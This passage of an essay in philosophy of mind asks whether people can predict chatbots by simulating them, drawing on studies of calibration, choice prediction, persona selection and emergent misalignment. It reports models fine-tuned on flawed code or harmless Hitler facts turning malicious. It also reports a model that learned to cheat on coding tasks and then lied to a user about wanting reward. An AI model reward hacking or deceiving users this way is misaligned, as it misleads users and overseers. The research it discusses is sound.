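Ben also has to decide whether to believe the chatbot when it sounds sure. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants knew too little about the subjects of the multiple-choice questions to check the answers themselves.

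The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities, hidden from participants, that the models assigned to their own answers. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The correct answer was rated higher about 75% to 78% of the time using the models' probabilities, but only 59% to 60% of the time using the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations.

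In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, whatever their internal probabilities. People were more confident in answers that were worded more confidently. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's judgements improved.

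People interpreted "I am not sure" reasonably, but the words didn't reliably reflect the information the model had. A simulator who asks when she herself would write a long, confident explanation will trust the model's explanation too much, and so will someone who applies the rule that people who explain things at length usually understand them.

### Predicting a model's choices

The clearest sign that people start from themselves when predicting a language model comes from an experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025). In January 2025, 300 people made a series of decisions about tokens worth real money, then predicted what a chatbot would choose, on average, when acting for a busy user. The researchers compared these predictions with GPT-4o's choices. In September, another 300 people made the same decisions and predicted the average choices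 of other participants.

| Decision | First group's choice | Prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice | Second group's choice | Prediction for other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 20 | 24 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 21 | 25 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 | 31 | 33 |
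| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 55% | 56% |

(In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate.)

The researchers describe a person's prediction with a simple formula:

*prediction = ρ × her own choice + (1 − ρ) × the average human choice + r × (the model's choice − the average human choice)*

Someone who predicted the model perfectly would have *r* = 1 and *ρ* = 0. Estimates of *r* ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Estimates of *ρ* ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. In the first decision, for example, a participant who gave away ten more tokens than another also expected GPT-4o to give about three and a half more.

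People who had been generous also predicted more generosity in a version of the giving task they had never done, so they weren't just repeating answers they remembered. People's own choices were linked about as strongly to their predictions about GPT-4o as to their predictions about other people.

The predictions about people were much more accurate, but people could have used the same method in both experiments. If everyone predicted their own choice, the average prediction would exactly match the average human choice, so the method would look successful only when the target was other people.

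### Simulation, theory or unfamiliarity

We would expect these results if people put themselves in the model's place and adjust too little. But He and colleagues offer other explanations. People may believe that developers design such systems to behave like humans, in which case they would be relying on a theory of machines. They may also find the task so unfamiliar that they fall back on the easiest answer. Or participants may have thought a good assistant would choose what its user wanted, and used their own preferences to guess what that was.

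There is also evidence that people have views about machines in particular. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* reports that people expected different responses to the same questions depending on whether a human or an AI would answer. For one set of questions, expected emotional support was 94% for humans and 58% for AI. People also expected more information and practical help from AI. So they don't simply treat a chatbot as another person, though they may still imagine themselves in its place after adjusting for the differences they expect.

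Unfamiliarity is harder to assess. People who used AI more often didn't predict GPT-4o's choices more accurately than people who used it less, and they projected their own choices onto it about as much. But people who use a chatbot to write letters have little chance to learn how it divides tokens. A better test would show people a model's choices over several weeks and see whether their predictions improved.

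The mug experiment suggests a way to test for simulation. People who own a mug want more money for it than they expected to, and they don't seem to have a theory that predicts this. Suppose owners and people without a mug both predict what price a chatbot would ask when selling a mug for someone. If owners predicted a higher price, they would probably be relying on their own valuation. If the two groups made the same predictions, owners would probably be relying on something else.

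For now, the experiment on choices gives the best evidence of projection. The other two experiments fit any of the three explanations. For example, a participant who expected Llama-2 to work out Alice's position might have imagined doing the puzzle, or might have assumed that similar puzzles require the same skill.

### Why the immunity argument doesn't extend to chatbots

Ben's simulation of the chatbot is a procedure, so it can't be false, however badly it works. But the immunity argument was attractive because it also explained how people could be right about one another without a theory. Ben can be right about Maya because his mind works much like hers, and as Barker noted, he needn't assume that it does. If his mind doesn't work like a chatbot's, simulation won't explain how he could be right about the chatbot.

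He can carry on without adjusting anything. He will then have no false theory of chatbots, but no good reason to trust his conclusions either. Or he can rely on generalisations that work for people:

- Someone who says she is sure usually is.
- Someone who can explain an answer at length usually understands it.
- Someone who knows who owns a restaurant can say which restaurant that person owns.

All three are roughly true of people but doubtful for at least some language models. If Ben uses them to conclude that the chatbot believes the menu is safe, his conclusion depends on claims that could be false. The same is true if he replaces them with claims about chatbots, such as "It forgets everything between conversations", which is false of products that save notes.

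A simulation theorist could reply that Ben doesn't need to hold any of these generalisations, because they only describe what his simulations tend to produce. That may be true of his first impression. But once he has learned that the chatbot's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy, he has to decide which of his impressions to keep, and he can't do that by using his own decision-making as a model of the chatbot's.

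This helps someone who doubts that chatbots have beliefs, since there are now definite claims to test, but it doesn't help an eliminativist who denies that people have them. If folk psychology failed to predict chatbots, that wouldn't show it was wrong about people.

The failure of these generalisations also doesn't prove that chatbots have no beliefs. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) maintains that language models have no mental states, only parameter values, but an eliminativist could equally say that people have only neurons. Either claim needs an argument that the physical description leaves no room for beliefs. People can also make mistakes about something and still be said to understand it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for judging other systems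 by an inflated idea of human competence.

The reversal curse is more relevant than most mistakes. If a model stores "Kenji Mori owns Yama Sushi" and "Yama Sushi belongs to Kenji Mori" separately, it could lose one and keep the other. That doesn't fit the commonsense idea of a single belief that a person can use in many ways. But the reversal curse is only evidence about how some models store some facts.

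### Seeing a chatbot as another "I"

People often feel that they are talking to someone when they use a chatbot, even if they know how it works. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that this is because, until recently, only people produced fluent, relevant language on any subject, so it made sense to assume a mind behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that even experts describe these systems in terms that assume the systems understand, which is in dispute.

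A deeper explanation is Gordon's claim that to see something as having a mind is to see it as another "I", in whose place one might imagine oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his 2005 argument, someone who couldn't simulate at all couldn't see anything as having a mind.

One might object that people can imagine being almost anything, including a bridge. Gordon replies that they can also imagine almost anything as having a mind, and that these two kinds of fanciful imagining accompany each other. He also allows that self-projection can be more or less successful, so Ben can see the chatbot as having a mind even though he predicted its reply wrongly.

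But this explains only how the chatbot strikes Ben. His readiness to imagine being it doesn't settle whether it has a mind. Gordon would also need to say what separates serious projection from the fanciful kind. If projection is serious when it yields good predictions, the experiment on tokens counts against treating projection onto GPT-4o as serious. If projection is serious when its target has a point of view, Ben would have to know whether the chatbot has one before he could tell whether his projection was serious.

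Language models also illustrate the encyclopedia's reply to Gordon, that people could predict behaviour from a theory of internal states without any such projection. The probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues extracted from the models predicted which answers were right much better than people's impressions did, and using those probabilities didn't require anyone to imagine being GPT-4o.

Gordon can accept this, because his claim is about seeing something as a subject, not about predicting it. An engineer might have a theory that predicts a chatbot's every reply from its internal states, yet never think of the chatbot as another "I" or ask whether it has a mind.

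## Whether training on human text makes language models easier to simulate

Ben wrongly expected the chatbot to warn him about the oyster sauce, but he got a lot right without thinking about it. He expected it to reply in ordinary English, stay on the subject of dinner and treat Maya's enjoyment as the point of the meal, and it did. Few machines would have met these expectations. A language model can because it learns by predicting text that people wrote, and what people write depends on how they think.

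### What predicting text requires

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, make this argument in *The Persona Selection Model*. They point out that a model can't reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some way of multiplying. Similarly, it can't continue a story well without keeping track of what the characters want and believe. In one story that a model completed, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Ben could have predicted this ending by imagining that he wanted the job.

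If a model has to capture how people reason in order to predict what they write, we should often be able to predict what it will say by asking what a person would say. But this argument supports the claim that models write like people more directly than the claim that they reason like people. Training pushes a model to produce the writer's words by any method that works. Copying the writer's reasoning may be the easiest method, but that claim needs evidence. The training text also comes from many people who disagree, so a model that predicted all of them perfectly wouldn't reason like any one of them.

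### A model trained to choose as people do

Psychologists have tested how closely a language model can match people's choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected the results of 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 participants had made more than ten million choices. In many of these experiments, participants chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards and had to learn which was better. The researchers turned each experiment into text and trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to predict the participants' choices. They left Llama's original weights unchanged and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They named the resulting model Centaur.

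In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants it hadn't trained on better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. It typically gave a participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models (converted from the paper's log-likelihoods). It also did well when the researchers changed the experiments. For example, the training data included a task about spaceships that look for treasure on other planets, and Centaur could still predict people's choices when the same task involved magic carpets.

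Llama's score without the extra training matters more for the argument from imitation, because that version was trained only on ordinary text. It typically gave the actual choice a probability of 56%, almost as high as the specialised models did. This is impressive, but the prompt included each participant's earlier choices, so Llama may have done well partly by continuing the pattern. Its training text may also have described some of the better-known experiments.

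Like people, Centaur seems to be worse at predicting machines than humans. In one study, participants predicted how a human or an artificial agent would act in simple economic games. When Centaur took the participants' place, it correctly predicted 64% of the human responses and 35% of the artificial ones. The original participants had shown a similar pattern.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts choices but deny that it explains them. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition", and notes that Binz and colleagues toned down their claim to have a unified model of human cognition in the final version of their paper. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) recommends carefully examining a model's training data before interpreting its performance in experiments. Centaur also does the tasks differently from people. After a hundred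 rounds, a participant has forgotten most of the early ones, but Centaur still has all of them in its input. Its uncertainty about a choice helps predict how long people took to make it, but Centaur itself takes no longer over hard choices than easy ones.

These differences wouldn't stop Ben from predicting Centaur about as well as he predicts strangers. But developers don't train commercial chatbots to choose as the average person would. GPT-4o, for example, cooperated far less often than people did in the prisoner's dilemma. So Centaur shows that a language model can become a good stand-in for people, but not that Ben's chatbot is one.

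### The network and the character

A model that has learned from millions of writers can continue a text in many voices, so Ben also needs to know whose place to imagine himself in. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) distinguish the "simulator", which is the network together with the procedure that picks each word, from the characters it produces, which they call "simulacra". On their view, a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, as a character in a play can, but the network has none, not even simulated ones.

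They illustrate the distinction with the game of twenty questions. Suppose Ben asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. In the chatbot's place, he would pick something, say a teapot, and answer every question about the teapot. The chatbot instead gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, without having a particular object in mind, and when Ben gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If he has it generate this last reply again, it may name a different object. A chatbot that can write private notes could avoid this by recording an object at the start.

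Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, which have learned only to predict text, and warned that further training might blur the distinction between the network and the characters it produces. Marks and colleagues argue that the distinction mostly remains. They say that a network learns to produce many kinds of characters in its first round of training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs or goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel.

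This suggests that Ben has been simulating the Assistant all along. When he asks himself what a helpful person would say about the menu, he is like a reader guessing a detective's next move. The reader's guess can be right because the author understood how people behave, but it can also be wrong because of the author's limitations. If a chemist in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not know any better. Some of the stranger chatbot errors, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9 or miscounting the letters in "strawberry", are ones no competent assistant would make. Marks and colleagues suggest that they resemble the author's own mistakes, because the network lacked the ability to simulate a competent assistant accurately.

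This explanation is plausible, but if human-like replies support the account and unhuman ones reveal only the network's limitations, it is hard to say which replies would count against it. The explanation also means that Ben can't predict such errors by simulating the Assistant, because he would need to know what the network is bad at.

The network sometimes does things that don't fit the Assistant's role. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. On heads, Claude would have to work out the odds of a dice roll, which is a kind of task it tends to prefer. On tails, it would have to help poison a city's water supply. Claude completed the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, the same network before its later training typically gave each side about 50%. Someone who simulated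 the Assistant would expect it to hope for heads, but not to influence how the coin landed. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant's traits may also appear in other text the network produces, or that the network itself may have acquired similar preferences. They say they don't know how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains.

### Bad code and bad character

If the Assistant resembles a person, people should be able to predict how training will change it. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that provides a good test. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the reply contains code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to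 give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, for instance that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were harmful in this way, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

This makes sense if one thinks about character. Someone who secretly puts security flaws into a beginner's program probably isn't kind otherwise. The researchers also trained a model on the same code, changing only the user's request so that it asked for insecure code, for example to use in a class. This model didn't become malicious in the same way, as one would expect if the apparent motive mattered, since there is nothing wrong with giving a teacher the examples she wants.

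Some evidence from inside the models also supports the explanation in terms of character. Marks and colleagues describe a study that found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger in the malicious versions. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better.

But hardly anyone predicted the result. Owain Evans, who supervised the study, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no theory that had implied it. His team also ran a small survey of experts before publishing, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that they found the result highly unexpected.

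The experts' surprise doesn't show that they tried to simulate the model and failed. Anyone can imagine being a malicious programmer and work out what he would say about artificial intelligence. The difficult part was to realise that the training would turn the Assistant into someone like that. Marks and colleagues now offer a principle that fills this gap:

*Training a model to give a certain reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply.*

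Ben couldn't have discovered this principle by putting himself in the Assistant's place. It is a claim about how networks learn, and it could be false. Someone who relies on it combines simulation with theory, like someone who uses general claims about voters to choose the inputs for a simulation of Maya.

The principle also fits two other results from Evans's team, although both were already known when Marks and colleagues stated it. The team trained a model on about 90 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music, without mentioning his name or his politics. The model then called itself Hitler and expressed his political views. The researchers had chosen this experiment with the Assistant's character in mind, so the result is better evidence than an explanation after the event. However, Evans says they adjusted the set-up to get the effect. They found a similar effect by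 accident when a model they had trained to use nineteenth-century bird names described the electric telegraph as a recent invention. But this doesn't happen with every model.

Other results fit the principle less well. Evans suggests that the model trained on insecure code became malicious in general because an assistant that was malicious only about code would have a very odd personality. Yet his team produced an assistant at least as odd by training a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, when they also included something poisonous. Asked how to make money quickly, this model suggested freelancing, but asked how to make money in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. This result can be reconciled with the principle by saying that the many harmless recipes ruled out a thoroughly bad character, but the principle would then fit any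 result unless someone specified in advance how many harmless examples this takes.

In another experiment, thinking about the model's character would not have helped predict the result. Researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any numbers that might relate to owls and trained a second model on the rest. The second model came to prefer owls too. The preference carried over when both models came from the same original network, but not when one was a GPT model and the other a Llama model. As Evans says, a person who developed a passion for owls wouldn't start choosing different numbers.

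Some researchers explain emergent misalignment without mentioning character. *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) suggests that training encourages malice in one area while nothing encourages the model to stay well-behaved elsewhere. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training and found that it could predict how well-behaved the answers would be afterwards. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is more fragile than earlier studies implied and may partly depend on superficial features of the training data.

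Researchers could test this fairly by describing several new kinds of training to people, asking them to predict what each would do to a model, and comparing their predictions with those based on the model's internal activity. If people predicted the effects of training well in the insecure code case but badly in the owl case, that would indicate when it helps to think of the Assistant as a person.

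### Adding 36 and 59

The imitation argument leaves open whether a model that gives human answers reaches them in a human way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using simple addition. Most people learn at school to work out 36 + 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The model instead does two calculations at once. One estimates the answer at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits to determine that the answer must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

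When asked how it got 95, however, the model describes carrying the 1. It learned that explanation from people explaining the school method, whereas it learned to add by getting sums right.

Other models use even stranger methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their positions, somewhat like adding on a clock face by moving the hand. On a ten-hour clock, for example, moving the hand nine hours on from 6 takes it to 5, the last digit of 15.

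If Ben puts himself in the place of Claude 3.5 Haiku, he will correctly predict both its answer and its explanation, and will be wrong only about how it got the answer. People also misreport their own thinking. The shoppers who preferred the garments on the right explained their choice by citing qualities that were the same in all the garments. So a false explanation doesn't by itself make a model unlike a person.

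The difference in method could still matter for predicting mistakes. Someone using the school method is most likely to slip when carrying. A system that estimates the total and looks up the last digit should have no special difficulty with carrying, but it will be wrong if its estimate is off by more than 5. Both might answer "85" to the same question for different reasons and make their next mistakes on different sums.

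### Rewarding results

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on whether a program runs or a proof is correct, it does not favour human ways of thinking. Marks and colleagues note that networks have learned to play chess and Go better than any person through reinforcement learning alone, without seeing any human games. A player who tries to predict such a network's move by asking what she would do in its position will often be wrong.

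Language models differ from these networks because they learn from human text first. Marks and colleagues expect later training to build on the characters a model can already produce, since this is easier than starting again. They found their account no less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased such later training. But this is their impression, and they work for a developer. They also accept that still more training, or tasks unlike anything people do, could make models less like human characters.

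Another question is whether models' written reasoning still reads like a person thinking. In an Anthropic experiment that Evans describes, a model learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tasks, and then behaved badly in other ways. When a user asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that it really wanted as much reward as possible, but that people wouldn't like this. It then told the user that its goal was to be helpful, which Ben would easily understand as a lie.

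In the same 2026 interview, Evans says that written reasoning is probably quite useful for detecting such problems in current models, though it can be confusing even when nothing is wrong. He adds that models are quickly getting better at reasoning without writing anything down, but that they aren't very good at controlling which of their thoughts they write down. These are an expert's impressions, not measurements. Marks and colleagues think the reasoning should stay readable if the network treats it as the Assistant's thoughts. If the network treats it only as a means of getting the right answer, the reasoning could turn into a private shorthand. They don't know which way the network treats it.

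Readable reasoning makes a model easier to simulate only if it reflects what the model does. Claude 3.5 Haiku clearly explained how it did its sum, but it described a method it hadn't used.

### Predicting an answer and attributing a belief

Whether Ben is simulating the model when he predicts "95" depends on the definition. If simulation only requires one state to resemble another in some significant respect, Ben's conclusion qualifies, assuming the model has mental states at all, because his conclusion and the model's are about the same sum and have the same result. The working definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also requires the two states to come from the same type of mechanism. If carrying the 1 and estimating the total are different types of mechanism, Ben isn't simulating the model, even though his prediction is right. If any mechanism for adding counts as the same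 type, he is, but then his conclusion also resembles a pocket calculator's output in the required way.

Ben can predict some systems without being much like them. To predict the calculator's answer, he only has to do the sum himself, because anything that adds correctly will get 95. Heal's point about rational thinking applies here too. If a conclusion follows from what Ben has told the chatbot, he can often predict that it will draw that conclusion by drawing it himself, however its network works. He needs to be more like the chatbot to predict its mistakes, or its choices when no answer is correct. For that, it helps if someone has already compared the model with people on similar questions, as Binz and colleagues did. A match on one set of questions is a weaker guide to questions of a different kind, as the comparison of 9.11 with 9.9 shows.

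Attributing a belief requires more than a correct prediction. We can predict that a calculator will add 36 and 59 to get 95, but nobody thinks it believes that they make 95. As the example of Inspector Clouseau showed, common sense takes beliefs to be states that can each have a separate role in producing what someone says. If the model explains that it got 95 by carrying the 1, we naturally credit it with the thought that there was a 1 to carry, even though no such thought helped produce the answer.

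Repeating a question can provide some evidence of whether a chatbot is making up its answers. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that it probably is if the answers vary widely. If it keeps giving the same false answer, it may have stored the wrong information. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may keep naming France as the football world champions. We would expect someone with a false belief to give the same answer each time, but a lookup table would do so too.

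Marks and colleagues describe a case in which even stable answers would be hard to interpret. Suppose developers train a chatbot to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might produce a character who knows the results and lies about them. Or it might usually produce a character who knows the results, but switch whenever the Olympics come up to one whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who is therefore telling the truth. Ben would get the same reply either way, and he could easily imagine himself giving it for either reason. To find out whether the character was lying, he would need to know what happened inside the network.
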